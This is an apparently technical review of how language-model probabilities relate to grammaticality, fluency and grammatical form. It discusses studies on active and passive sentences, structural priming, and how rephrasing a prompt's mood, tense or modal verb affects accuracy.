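Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Mandarin Chinese, including 67,000 pairs with deliberately implausible content. They scored the English pairs with GPT-2 and with a Llama 3 model about 560 times its size, and the Chinese pairs with Chinese versions of GPT-2 and of a smaller Llama 3. In both languages, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as expected if both message and grammar affect a sentence's probability. If grammar alone determined it, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same very low probability.

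This rules out grammar alone as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the shared message is responsible, because the two sentences in a pair also share nearly all their words and are about equally long. Even a model that used only word frequencies would give them similar log-probabilities.

Comparing the probabilities with human ratings is a harder test. People had rated each sentence separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The English pairs came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the 213 Chinese pairs came from a syntax textbook. Hu and colleagues dropped the quarter of the pairs whose sentences differed most letter by letter. One of the original pairs matched "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" with a sentence about bruised apples, which has a different message. In the remaining pairs, a larger difference in rating tended to go with a larger difference in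 log-probability, in both languages. Because both sentences in these pairs have nearly the same message, the differences mostly reflect how serious the error is.

The agreement with people should weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning. It did in English, but the Chinese results showed no clear decline. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how much their meanings differed, that the Chinese embeddings were less accurate, or that Chinese speakers judge sentences by somewhat different criteria. The small sample alone may explain the result. About 160 Chinese pairs remained after filtering, so dividing them into ten groups by difference in meaning leaves about 16 pairs in each, too few for a reliable correlation.

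The standard test of a model's grammar compares the probabilities of two closely matched sentences, one grammatical and one not, instead of using ratings. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, considered requiring that ungrammatical sentences have a probability of zero, but rejected this because most applications have to tolerate errors. They required only that the grammatical sentence be the more probable of the two. This was true of about 80% of pairs in Hu and colleagues' English collections. Their account doesn't determine what went wrong in the other 20%. The model may not have learned the rule, or the two sentences may have expressed messages of different probability, as with the moons. Unless someone checks the messages independently, almost any failure can be attributed to a badly matched pair.

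### Why no threshold separates the grammatical sentences

Without the pairing, the scores separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much less well. None of Hu and colleagues' scores ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one more than 75% of the time. Researchers call this share the AUC, because it equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of grammatical sentences that score above a threshold against the share of ungrammatical ones that do, as the threshold falls. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 is perfect separation.

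Hu and colleagues' formulas explain how a model can do well on matched pairs and badly on unrelated sentences. Suppose that an error always lowers a sentence's log-probability by 5 nats, and that the log-probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 nats. In a perfectly matched pair, both sentences have the same message, so the grammatical one is always more probable. For two sentences drawn at random, the difference between their messages has a standard deviation of about 14 nats, which often outweighs the 5 nats for the error, and the AUC is only 0.64. If a correction for length and word frequency halves the spread of the messages' log-probabilities, the AUC rises to 0.76, even though the model is no more sensitive to errors than before.

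Noam Chomsky anticipated the result in 1957. He argued that if word sequences were ranked by how closely they statistically approximate English, the list would have "grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout". His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which nobody had any reason to say but people recognize as grammatical, unlike "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless".

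Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, argue that no positive probability threshold can admit every grammatical sentence. The probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and any other positive threshold also admits only a finite number. But English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because there is no longest one. One sentence in their data, about hunting, had an average rating of 3.69 out of 4, although it occurred only once in a corpus of almost five million sentences. They would have been very surprised to find it in another corpus of the same size.

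Leivada, Dentella and Günther were more critical in 2024, in a passage that Hu and colleagues quote. They argued that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matching one, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people in an important way. Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts poor separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences even for a model that knows the grammar, and that a fair test has to suit whoever takes it. This is a good defence of using matched pairs to find out what a model has learned, but they also concede that a model's probabilities can't be used to judge a single sentence on its own, as people can.

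### Odd content and bad grammar

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rise in surprisal identifies bad grammar even in matched sentences. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways.

| Ending | Type of change | Expected rise in surprisal |
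|---|---|---|
| cold beer | less frequent but normal | smallest |
| cold tears | grammatical but odd in practice | small |
| cold laptops | grammatical but makes no sense | medium |
| water cold | ungrammatical word order | largest |

Surprisal was not a good sign of ungrammaticality, because ungrammatical endings like *water cold* did not stand out. In all eight models, the three kinds of abnormal ending raised surprisal more than *cold beer* did. But endings like *cold laptops* raised it more than the ungrammatical ones, by about 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations. Endings like *cold tears* raised it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models, and more in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability is too coarse a measure to reveal what a model has learned about syntax.

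The experiment shows that high surprisal alone isn't enough to determine its cause, but it weakens the case for Hu and colleagues' use of matched pairs less than the title suggests. Replacing *water* with *laptops* changes the message to one that hardly anyone expresses, so Hu and colleagues' account also predicts a large rise in surprisal. Changing *cold water* to *water cold* keeps the message the same, and the models did prefer the grammatical version in that case. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of grammatical error. Spanish and other languages in the training data put the adjective after the noun, which may have made *water cold* less surprising than other errors would be.

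Even if a model's probabilities mix grammar with everything else, its internal states may still represent grammar separately. To test this, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers inside a model as it processed ordinary English sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On English test sets labelled by people, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did. It was worse than the probabilities at separating plausible from implausible sentences, which suggests that it had learned grammar more than plausibility.

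The English probe also worked on some other languages. On unpaired Swedish sentences with Gemma-2-9B, the probe had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for probability. Probability was more accurate than the probe on matched Dutch pairs, which is expected if matching removes most of what makes probability unreliable.

The probe might still have relied on probability, since damaged sentences are usually improbable. To check this, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, reversed the usual relationship by training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule, but across 25 models, average accuracy on new sentences fell by at most 3.19 percentage points. The models therefore contain information about grammar that is distinct from a sentence's overall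 probability, though this result doesn't show how much they use it when they predict the next word.

### From probability to fluency

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, and acceptable to the extent that native speakers find it natural. These two properties don't always match. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks a rule of agreement, but Wang and colleagues note that people often make this error when a plural noun comes just before the verb. A grammatical sentence can be unacceptable because it is hard to follow or makes no sense. In evaluations of generated text, "fluency" means something close to acceptability and is also based on human ratings.

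Lau and colleagues measured how well probability predicts such ratings. They used software to translate 2,500 sentences from the British National Corpus into another language and back, which introduced errors of varying severity, and asked people to rate the results. The log-probabilities from a small neural network had a correlation of 0.32 with the average ratings. With SLOR, which corrects for length and word frequency, the correlation was 0.53. For comparison, one person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.7 with the average of the others.

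The correction doesn't always help. On 133 sentences from a linguistics textbook, SLOR lowered the same network's correlation from 0.32 to 0.23. Machine translation often leaves several obvious faults in a sentence, whereas linguists write examples to isolate one subtle point. A score that works on clumsy text may therefore be much less useful for choosing between two careful paraphrases.

Newer models and better corrections have brought model scores closer to human ratings. The fitted score of Tjuatja and colleagues had a correlation with human ratings up to 0.33 higher than the uncorrected log-probability did. For the models that gained most, the fitted score closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and the 0.86 agreement between two groups of human raters. Larger models needed less correction for rare words because they were better at predicting them from context. For example,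 a good model gives the word *yak* a reasonable probability in an article on Tibetan farming, where a reader wouldn't find it strange.

Context affects people's judgments of sentences too. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) cites two studies in which people rated poor sentences higher, and good ones lower, inside a document than in isolation. So neither the rating nor the probability of an isolated sentence fully describes how it will read in use.

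The way surprisal is distributed within a sentence helps predict how people rate it. Lau and colleagues also scored sentences by their least expected words, after adjusting for how rare each word is in general. On sentences from English Wikipedia, the score of the third-worst word correlated with human ratings at 0.62, compared with 0.57 for SLOR and 0.51 for the single worst word. One unexpected word may be an unusual choice, but several are more likely to mean that the sentence is faulty. A paraphrase that is 4 nats less probable because of one jarring word is more suspect than one whose extra surprisal is spread thinly over a longer sentence.

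Rarity may still affect fluency. People find "What did Mary say that John bought?" natural and "What did Mary whine that John bought?" awkward, although the two questions have the same structure. *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures* (Poliak, Chen and Gibson, 2025) attributes such differences to the probabilities of the words and the construction. If this explanation is right, a wording that breaks no rule can seem unnatural partly because people rarely use it.

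But many rare wordings read well. In the teacher and laptop example, nine out of ten writers chose the active, but the passive is still ordinary English. A lower probability is reasonable evidence of lower fluency when the two sentences have the same meaning and similar length, and the gap is larger than differences in usage can explain. A gap of 2 nats between an active sentence and its passive is too small, because usage alone could explain all of it.

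## How far does a sentence's probability move when its grammar changes?

Nearly all the direct evidence concerns voice. Researchers have compared the scores of active and passive sentences for many verbs. For mood, tense and modal verbs, most of the evidence comes from the perplexity of prompts, which is a much less precise measure.

### Active and passive sentences

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) ran the main controlled study of voice in *Event knowledge in large language models*. They tested whether models assign higher probabilities to likely events than to unlikely ones, and included passives to see whether the result depended on sentence form. Their main dataset has 391 items, each starting from a short sentence such as "The teacher bought the laptop". Every item also has a passive version, a version with the two nouns swapped ("The laptop bought the teacher"), and the passive of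 the swapped version. Many items have a partner with nearly the same meaning in different words, such as "The instructor purchased the computer".

The five models were BERT from 2018, RoBERTa and GPT-2 from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and MPT from 2023. All are base models, and the results are historical, since even MPT is several generations old. For comparison, people rated each sentence's plausibility from 1 to 7. The table shows how strongly the scores of the two sentences in a pair correlated.

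| Pair | Words | Meaning | Correlation in models | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active and passive | nearly the same | same | 0.79 to 0.93 | 0.96 |
| synonymous sentences | different | nearly the same | 0.27 to 0.56 | 0.90 |
| nouns swapped | same | different | 0.57 to 0.95 | -0.29 and -0.17 |

Kauf and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the models generalize well across active and passive sentences, but only partly across synonyms. Replacing *teacher* with *instructor* and *bought* with *purchased* changes the ranking of sentences far more than switching between active and passive.

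People judged the event while the models scored the sentence, so the human correlation of 0.96 is not a target for the models. Changing a sentence's voice doesn't affect whether a teacher might buy a laptop, but it does affect how often people write the sentence. A model's correlation may fall below 0.96 simply because its probabilities reflect that difference in usage.

### Why a high correlation is not invariance

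A constant difference between two sets of scores does not affect their correlation. If every passive sentence had a log-probability exactly 4 nats lower than its active version, the correlation would be 1, even though each passive would be only about 1/55 as probable. Correlations of 0.79 to 0.93 could therefore occur with a large average gap or with none.

They do contain information about how much the gap varies. If the active and passive scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of $r$, then

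$$\text{standard deviation of the gap} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

The gap's standard deviation is 0.37σ for a correlation of 0.93 and 0.65σ for a correlation of 0.79. If σ were 10 nats, the gap would typically differ from its average by about 4 to 6 nats, so the passive would lower the probability much more in some sentences than in others.

The last row of the table further weakens the case for invariance. "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" describe different events, and people's ratings of such pairs show no positive correlation. Yet BERT's scores for pairs with two people or animals correlated at 0.95, slightly above its 0.93 for active and passive. A model that mostly added up how common the words are would produce both results. Shared words can't fully explain the correlations, since RoBERTa's fell to 0.57 when one of the swapped nouns was an inanimate object.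 But they explain enough that the active–passive correlation is weak evidence that a model recognizes the same event in both voices.

Kauf and colleagues also ran a more informative test of whether a model gave the plausible sentence a higher score than its swapped version. The two versions have exactly the same words, and because both are in the same voice, any constant amount by which the passive lowers scores also cancels. In the active, the plausible sentence scored higher in 93% to 98% of pairs with an inanimate object, such as the teacher and the laptop, and in 74% to 84% of pairs with two people or animals. Results for the passive were similar. The scores therefore often reflected who did what to whom in either voice, even though they depended heavily on the words.

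Kauf and colleagues also fitted a regression to estimate how much plausibility, word frequency, sentence length and voice each contributed to the scores. Voice had a significant main effect only in RoBERTa and BERT. In BERT, the coefficient for voice was about three times as large as the one for making an event between two people or animals implausible (0.13 against 0.04).

The other three models may still have given active and passive sentences different probabilities. The passive adds *was* and *by*, and the regression treats length as a separate factor, with greater length lowering scores in all five models. The regression therefore attributes some of the passive's effect on the score to length. RoBERTa and BERT also don't calculate a sentence probability in the usual sense. They learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, so their score adds up the log-probability of each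 token given the tokens before and after it. The other three models do calculate a sentence probability, and for them the regression found no significant main effect of voice beyond that of length.

### The gap depends on the verb

Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, measured the difference in probability between 140 active sentences, such as "A boy dropped the cup", and passives that keep the doer, such as "The cup was dropped by a boy". The sentences used 28 verbs, 18 of which linguists had described as resisting the passive. One of these is *last*, which is fine in "Her speech lasted seventeen minutes" but not in "Seventeen minutes was lasted by her speech".

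On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the active sentences 88.5 on average and the passives 66.4. Much of this drop comes from the unusual selection of verbs. The drop was 61.9 points for *last*, *require* and *take* with a length of time, but only 8.9 points for *hit*, *push*, *wash*, *drop* and *carry*. Leong and Linzen suggest that even ordinary passives score slightly lower because people saw them without context, which passives need more than actives do.

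They trained five small models with GPT-2's design on 100 million words of web text, roughly as much language as an English speaker encounters by adolescence. For each pair, they took the difference between the total log-probabilities of the two sentences. This gap correlated with the drop in human ratings at 0.91 when averaged by verb and at 0.65 for individual pairs. This is better evidence than Kauf and colleagues' correlations, because subtracting one sentence's score from the other's removes most of the influence of their shared words. Still, a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two reached a correlation of 0.68 when averaged by verb, so part of the effect comes from short sequences that hardly anyone writes, such as "was lasted by".

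The size of the gap depends on how the sentences are scored. In *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, Leong and Linzen (2023) had earlier divided each log-probability by the number of tokens, because every passive was two words longer. With this correction, their model trained on 100 million words showed almost no drop for *strengthened* and *discharged*. As in the invented laptop example, the passive's extra words lowered the log-probability per token only a little. Across four sizes of the original GPT-2, the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 and was highest for the smallest model.

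A perfect predictor's gap between the active and passive forms would reflect how often writers use each. To test whether usage causes the gap, Leong and Linzen retrained their models on altered text. In one version, a verb that readily forms passives appeared in the passive much less often. In another, a verb that resists the passive appeared with the subjects and objects of a verb that allows it. Those subjects and objects suggested that the verb's action changes the thing acted on. A verb's frequency in the passive and its meaning both affected the models' scores, but neither accounted for the whole difference between verbs. This evidence is unusually strong because the experimenters changed the suspected cause instead of only observing a correlation.

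*Light or Full Verb?* (Franzon, Rosàs Gómez and Wanner, 2026) compares active and passive sentences in English, French and Spanish, using six newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma-3-270M. Some of the sentences have a light verb, such as *made* in "they made a decision", where most of the meaning is in *decision*. In others, such as "they made a cake", the verb has its full meaning. The passive versions are "a decision was made" and "a cake was made".

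Surprisal was measured at the final noun in active sentences and at the final verb in passive ones. It was lower with light verbs in all 36 combinations of model, language and voice. For Qwen3.5-0.8B in English, the difference was 1.04 nats in the active and 1.33 in the passive, or factors of about 2.8 and 3.8 in probability. In French, it was 2.05 nats in the active but only 0.58 in the passive. The verb and noun in a familiar pair help predict each other in both orders, but not always equally well.

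Because each voice ends with a different word, the active figures measure how well the models predict a noun from a verb, and the passive figures measure how well they predict a verb from a noun. The passives also leave out *they*. The figures therefore don't show the gap between active and passive sentences. Measuring that gap would require adding up the surprisal of every token and keeping the doer in both versions. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for current open-weight models, so it is unclear whether the gap has changed since GPT-2 and MPT.

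### Does a new word carry over from active to passive?

Models encounter common verbs in both the active and passive voice during training. Their scores for the two forms could therefore agree even if they learned each form separately, without a general rule that connects them. Experiments with invented words test for such a rule.

In *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?*, Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022) taught models two new nouns, *thax* for things that people give and *ricket* for those who receive them. They trained the models on a few active sentences, such as "I gave a student the thax". The models then had to choose which new noun belonged in each blank in sentences such as "A ___ was given the ___". BERT and RoBERTa put the nouns in the right places in 100% of the matching passives, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did so in at least 97.5%.

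Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, found similar but weaker transfer with the verbs *spray* and *load*. Accuracy was between 81% and 89% across 78 sentence structures. The researchers then invented a verb, *blork*, and showed it to the models only in active sentences. Six nouns always appeared as its subject and six others as its object. They chose nouns with no clear bias toward either position, so the models couldn't treat *blork* as a variant of a verb from their training.

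This time, transfer to the passive mostly failed. A model was correct when it gave a noun a higher probability in its correct position than in the other one, so guessing would give 50%. The eight models (BERT, its relatives and retrained copies) scored between 64% and 80% on active sentences with the usual word order. On passives with the doer at the end, they scored between 21% and 56%, and only the original BERT was above 50%. Most of the models had apparently learned which nouns come before *blorked* and which come after it. The passive reverses that order, so what they learned gives the wrong answer.

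The two results are compatible because the tasks require different knowledge. With a new noun and a known verb, a model only has to identify what kind of noun it is. Wilson and colleagues found that the models' representations of the new noun for the thing sprayed or loaded resembled those of substance nouns. The models had already learned in their original training where such nouns go in active and passive sentences with *spray*, so they needed no rule to connect the two. With a new verb, a model has no earlier passives to rely on, so it needs a general rule that the object of an active sentence becomes the subject of the passive, whatever the verb.

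The training also differed between the new nouns and the verb, which makes the failure less conclusive. For the nouns, the researchers adjusted only the numbers that represent those words. This did not teach the models *blork* even in the active, so for the verb the researchers adjusted the whole network, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. A better way of teaching the verb might have produced more transfer. Wilson and colleagues also knew of no experiment showing that people pass this exact test, although someone who hears "I just blorked the mushroom!" would probably understand "The mushroom was just blorked!"

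Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, found partial transfer in an easier task. They trained small models from scratch on about a million tokens of newspaper text, then tested them on verbs that had appeared in that text only in the active voice. The models had to recognize that a verb with an object can form a passive ("The doctor was cured yesterday") and that one without an object can't ("The doctor was arrived yesterday"), but they didn't have to decide which noun goes where.

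Wilcox and colleagues divided the verbs into eight groups by frequency. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, performed above chance in five groups. Two models that also learned from sentence diagrams did so in six, so explicit information about structure helped a little. When several adverbs were added between *was* and the verb, the LSTM was above chance in only one group.

All these models are small and use designs from 2020 or earlier, and current models may generalize better. For the older ones, similar scores in both voices don't guarantee that a rare verb will behave the same way.

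### Mood, tense and modal verbs

Apart from voice, the most systematic figures are the prompt perplexities that Leidinger and colleagues calculated for five models on six datasets. Commands had a lower perplexity than statements in 26 of the 30 comparisons, the same perplexity in one, and a higher perplexity in three, all on question-answering datasets. The largest difference was for LLaMA 30b, a 2023 base model, on one-line film reviews, where its perplexity was 13.21 for commands, 13.53 for questions and 13.66 for statements.

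The differences are small partly because of how Leidinger and colleagues calculated them. They averaged perplexity over 500 test items, each containing both the instruction and a review. Changing the instruction's grammatical mood leaves the review text the same, which dilutes the effect on the average. On longer film reviews, LLaMA 30b's perplexity differed by only 0.07 between commands and statements.

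A lower perplexity also doesn't make the commands more probable as whole strings. "Tell me if you find this movie review positive" is three words longer than "You find this movie review positive". Suppose the statement and its review total 50 tokens, and the command and the same review total 53. At LLaMA 30b's perplexities, the statement version has a total surprisal of about 131 nats and the command version about 137.

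Changing the tense or modal verb affects length less, so perplexity is a better guide here, but the differences are small. On the one-line reviews, LLaMA 30b's perplexity was 13.57 for the past tense, 13.55 for the present and 13.50 for the future. Among modal verbs, it ranged from 13.46 for *might* and *would* to 13.58 for *may*, a difference of about 0.4 nats of log probability over 50 tokens. OPT 1.3b, another base model, had the widest range, from 8.48 for *must* to 8.77 for *might* on the long reviews. One changed word should barely affect the average over a long review, so a few extreme reviews may account for much of this difference.

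The same figures show no consistent effect of voice. Passive prompts had lower perplexity than active ones in 16 of 20 comparisons on film reviews and on tests of whether one text follows from another. On question answering, they had higher perplexity in all ten comparisons. Leidinger and colleagues used the same prompts for every dataset within a task, so the difference between tasks may come from the wordings they chose for each one.

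Wilcox and colleagues tested the change from statement to question more directly. A statement that begins "The president is" shows that *president* is singular, and a model that has learned this should assign the noun a higher probability after "Is the" than after "Are the". The nouns they used had never appeared in a yes-or-no question in the training text, where statements outnumbered such questions by about a thousand to one. Knowledge from statements carried over to questions imperfectly. The LSTM was above chance in all eight frequency groups, but no model's accuracy exceeded 70%.

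No study appears to compare the total probabilities of matched statements, questions and commands, or of sentences that differ only in tense or modal verb. We therefore largely don't know how much these changes affect a sentence's probability, including how much less probable a question is than the matching statement.

### The effect of the preceding sentence

The gap in probability between two forms also depends on the text before them. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard or read, which psychologists call structural priming. Tests of this effect in language models usually use verbs of giving, which allow a prepositional form ("Lucy gave a bag to Divya") and a double-object form ("Lucy gave Divya a bag"). The model first reads a different sentence, the prime, in one of the two forms. It shows structural priming if the prime raises the probability of the matching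 form.

*Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) calculates this from the probabilities of both target sentences:

$$P_N(\text{prepositional} \mid \text{prime}) = \frac{P(\text{prepositional} \mid \text{prime})}{P(\text{prepositional} \mid \text{prime}) + P(\text{double object} \mid \text{prime})}$$

The priming effect is the difference between this value after a prepositional prime and after a double-object prime. The division is useful because a prime about gifts could make both targets more probable without favouring either form. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) uses the same measure.

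In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) found that structural priming depends on the words the prime and target share, as well as on grammar. The effect is also stronger when the prime contains rarer elements, as it is in people. An unexpected structure seems to change a model's predictions more than an expected one.

Those measurements compare two fixed sentences, but a model generating text can continue in many other ways. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) also found priming in generated text, especially when the sentences made sense together. The double-object form increased more in relative terms, while the more common prepositional form increased more in absolute terms. In an invented example, priming doubles the double-object form from 4% to 8% of completions and raises the prepositional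 form from 30% to 40%, a smaller relative increase but a larger gain in percentage points.

If voice behaves the same way, a passive should be less surprising after other passives than at the start of a text. Kauf et al. and Leong and Linzen scored their sentences in isolation, so the gaps they found may be larger than those in a document that already contains many passives.

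## How much do a model's answers change when an instruction is rephrased grammatically?

Rephrasing an instruction usually changes a model's accuracy by less than four percentage points, but occasionally by more than 20. The best grammatical form depends on the model and the test. Most of the direct evidence comes from Leidinger and colleagues, who describe their 2023 experiment as the first controlled study of the question. Later experiments cover newer chat models but sort rewordings into broader groups.

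### The models and the tasks

Leidinger and colleagues ran their 550 handwritten prompts on five models from Meta, using items from six datasets. LLaMA 30b, OPT 1.3b and OPT 30b are base models, and OPT-IML 1.3b and OPT-IML 30b are instruction-tuned versions of OPT. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that a network learns in training. All five models date from 2022 or 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

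| Dataset | Task | Permitted answers | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | judge a one-line film review | yes, no | 50% |
| IMDB | judge a longer film review | yes, no | 50% |
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | A, B | 50% |
| ARC-E | answer an easy school science question | A, B, C, D | 25% |
| RTE | decide whether one text follows from another | yes, no | 50% |
| CB | the same, with a third option for unclear cases | yes, no, maybe | 33% |

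The prompts contained no worked examples, so the models had to rely on the instruction. OPT-IML's training included both film-review datasets but none of the other four.

### Statements, questions and commands

Grammatical mood had the largest effects. On SST, OPT 1.3b was right 65.0% of the time with instructions phrased as statements, 88.0% with questions and 76.9% with commands. These are averages over eight wordings, and not all the statements did badly.

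| Wording, as a statement | Statement | Question | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| You find this movie review positive | 89.4 | 89.8 | 85.8 |
| You want to watch this movie based on this movie review | 84.4 | 88.4 | 74.6 |
| You like the movie based on this movie review | 83.6 | 89.2 | 80.0 |
| The label for this movie review is positive | 58.8 | 90.4 | 76.8 |
| This movie review is positive | 58.0 | 90.2 | 80.8 |
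| This movie review makes people want to watch this movie | 54.8 | 88.4 | 75.2 |
| This is a good movie | 47.0 | 88.2 | 73.6 |
| This movie review makes people think this is a good movie | 43.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 |

Nearly all of the 23-point gap comes from the five statements that don't begin with "You". "You find this movie review positive" scored almost the same as its matching question. "This is a good movie" scored 41 points below "Is this a good movie", so at least 41% of the model's answers changed. Placed above a review, that statement doesn't look like an instruction and could be somebody's opinion of the film.

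Commands had the highest average in 14 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, questions in 13 and statements in three. Leidinger and colleagues had expected statements to do worst, since people rarely use them to ask for something. But on BoolQ, LLaMA 30b scored 72.0% with statements, 67.8% with questions and 64.6% with commands. On IMDB, the highest score for any wording was 97.6%, which OPT-IML 1.3b reached with the statement "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie".

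Instruction tuning didn't remove the effect. OPT-IML 30b averaged 71.3% on IMDB when instructions were phrased as statements and 89.9% when they were phrased as questions. Leidinger and colleagues found smaller differences in Flan-T5 XL, an instruction-tuned Google model with a different design. The largest was on RTE, where the model scored 86.1% with statements, 88.8% with questions and 90.9% with commands.

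### Active and passive

Whether an instruction was active or passive mattered much less. The difference was under one percentage point in half of the 30 combinations. Active instructions did better in 18, passive ones did better in 11, and one was a tie. Leidinger and colleagues had tested the idea that active sentences would work better because they are simpler, shorter and more common, but their results give this idea little support.

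The largest difference favoured the passive. LLaMA 30b scored 67.6% on BoolQ with active instructions and 73.9% with passive ones, and the passive was better in nine of the ten pairs. However, the pairs differ in more than voice. "Could you answer the question" is a polite request, while its passive, "Could the question be answered", asks whether an answer is possible. Changing the verb and object within the active voice made a difference four times as large as the average effect of voice. "Could you infer the correct answer" scored 84%, and "Could you choose the best answer to the question" scored 59%.

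The scores in this comparison are all whole percentages, which suggests that they come from about 100 test questions instead of the 500 that Leidinger and colleagues report. Another part of the study repeats nine of the ten active prompts, and the scores there are in steps of 0.2 points, as expected with 500 test questions. LLaMA 30b averaged 67.2% on these nine prompts in the first set of results and 61.7% in the second. Active and passive prompts were tested on the same questions, so the comparison between them is still reasonably fair, but the size of the advantage could be quite different on another sample.

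### Past, present and future

Changing the tense also had little effect in most cases. The best and worst tenses differed by less than one point in more than half of the combinations, and on BoolQ by less than one point for every model. The exception was SST, where OPT 1.3b scored 88.0% in the present tense, 76.6% in the future and 71.1% in the past. OPT 30b instead scored lowest in the present, with 79.9%, compared with 87.4% in the future and 85.8% in the past.

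One of the results that Leidinger and colleagues single out is less secure. OPT-IML 30b scored about 96% on IMDB with past-tense and future-tense instructions but only 89.9% with present-tense ones. The present-tense instructions are the same active questions used in the comparison of moods, so each model's average for them should be the same in both comparisons. On SST, this is true of all five models. On IMDB, the averages differ for four models, by as much as 21 points for OPT 1.3b, which suggests that the tense comparison was a separate run. Only OPT-IML 30b has the same average in both, 89.93%, so its present-tense figure may come from the mood comparison's run and its past and future figures from the tense comparison's run. The other four models' figures show no sign of this mixing, and their IMDB scores varied by at most 1.7 points between tenses.

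Changing a question's tense can also change the correct answer. Wahle (2025) notes in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* that "I went to the party" and "I'll go to the party" are typically not paraphrases. A model can reasonably treat "Did you find this movie review positive?" like the present-tense question, but it refers to an earlier reading at an unspecified time.

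### Modal verbs

On SST, OPT 30b scored 82.9% when the instruction contained *must* and 66.0% when it contained *might*. All eight wordings scored higher with *must*, but the gain was 0.8 points for "make people want to watch this movie" and 32.6 points for "the label for this movie review".

The models' scores don't follow the literal meanings of these verbs, which would lead them to answer *yes* more readily to *might* than to *must*. Of the seven modal verbs, LLaMA 30b scored lowest on SST with *must*, at 75.5%, and highest with *would*, at 86.0%. OPT 30b scored highest with *must* on SST but lowest with it on IMDB, although the instructions were the same and both datasets consist of film reviews.

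On the question-answering datasets, changing the modal verb is less likely to change the correct answer. For example, "Which answer should be correct" and "Which answer would be correct" have the same correct option. The averages still varied with the modal verb, by 5.1 points for LLaMA 30b on BoolQ and 5.4 for OPT 30b on ARC-E, so differences in meaning between the verbs can't explain all of the variation.

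The next table compares the accuracy spreads for the four properties, calculated from each form's average for every combination of model and dataset.

| Property | Forms compared | Median spread (points) | Largest spread (points) | Where the largest occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 3 | 2.4 | 28.5 | OPT-IML 1.3b on SST |
| Voice | 2 | 0.9 | 6.3 | LLaMA 30b on BoolQ |
| Tense | 3 | 0.9 | 16.9 | OPT 1.3b on SST |
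| Modal verb | 7 | 3.5 | 16.9 | OPT 30b on SST |

Modal verbs have the highest median partly because there are seven of them. Mood and tense have three forms each, so we can reasonably conclude that mood mattered more than tense.

### Good wordings transfer poorly

With one prompt phrased as a statement, OPT-IML 1.3b reached 97.6% accuracy on IMDB but only 51.6% on SST, barely better than guessing. Leidinger and colleagues found many such drops, both between datasets and between models. When they used one model's best wording with another model, accuracy often fell by more than 20 points on film reviews and more than five on BoolQ and CB.

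The pattern is clearest in OPT 1.3b, where the wordings that worked best on the short reviews in SST were among the worst on the long reviews in IMDB. Of the 24 statements, questions and commands about film reviews, the nine that scored above 85% on SST scored only 50% to 67% on IMDB. The five that scored below 60% on SST scored 76% to 78% on IMDB.

A general leaning towards *yes* or *no* would explain this. Suppose a model answers *no* too often for the short reviews in SST and *yes* too often for the long ones in IMDB. A wording that raises the probability of *yes* for every review will then improve its accuracy on SST and reduce it on IMDB. The model may still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones as well as before, because the wording has only moved the point at which it switches between answers. This explanation fits the reversals better than the idea that the model understands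 some grammatical forms and not others, though accuracy alone can't confirm it.

The same thing may have happened with the longest of the eight wordings. OPT 30b scored 27.4% on SST with "Would this movie review make people think this is a good movie". A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%, since SST has similar numbers of positive and negative reviews. A score far below that means the model distinguished positive from negative reviews but mostly chose the wrong word. A change in how strongly the model leans toward one answer can't produce this by itself, so at least some wordings must also affect how the model connects its answer to the review.

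### How much of the variation is due to grammar?

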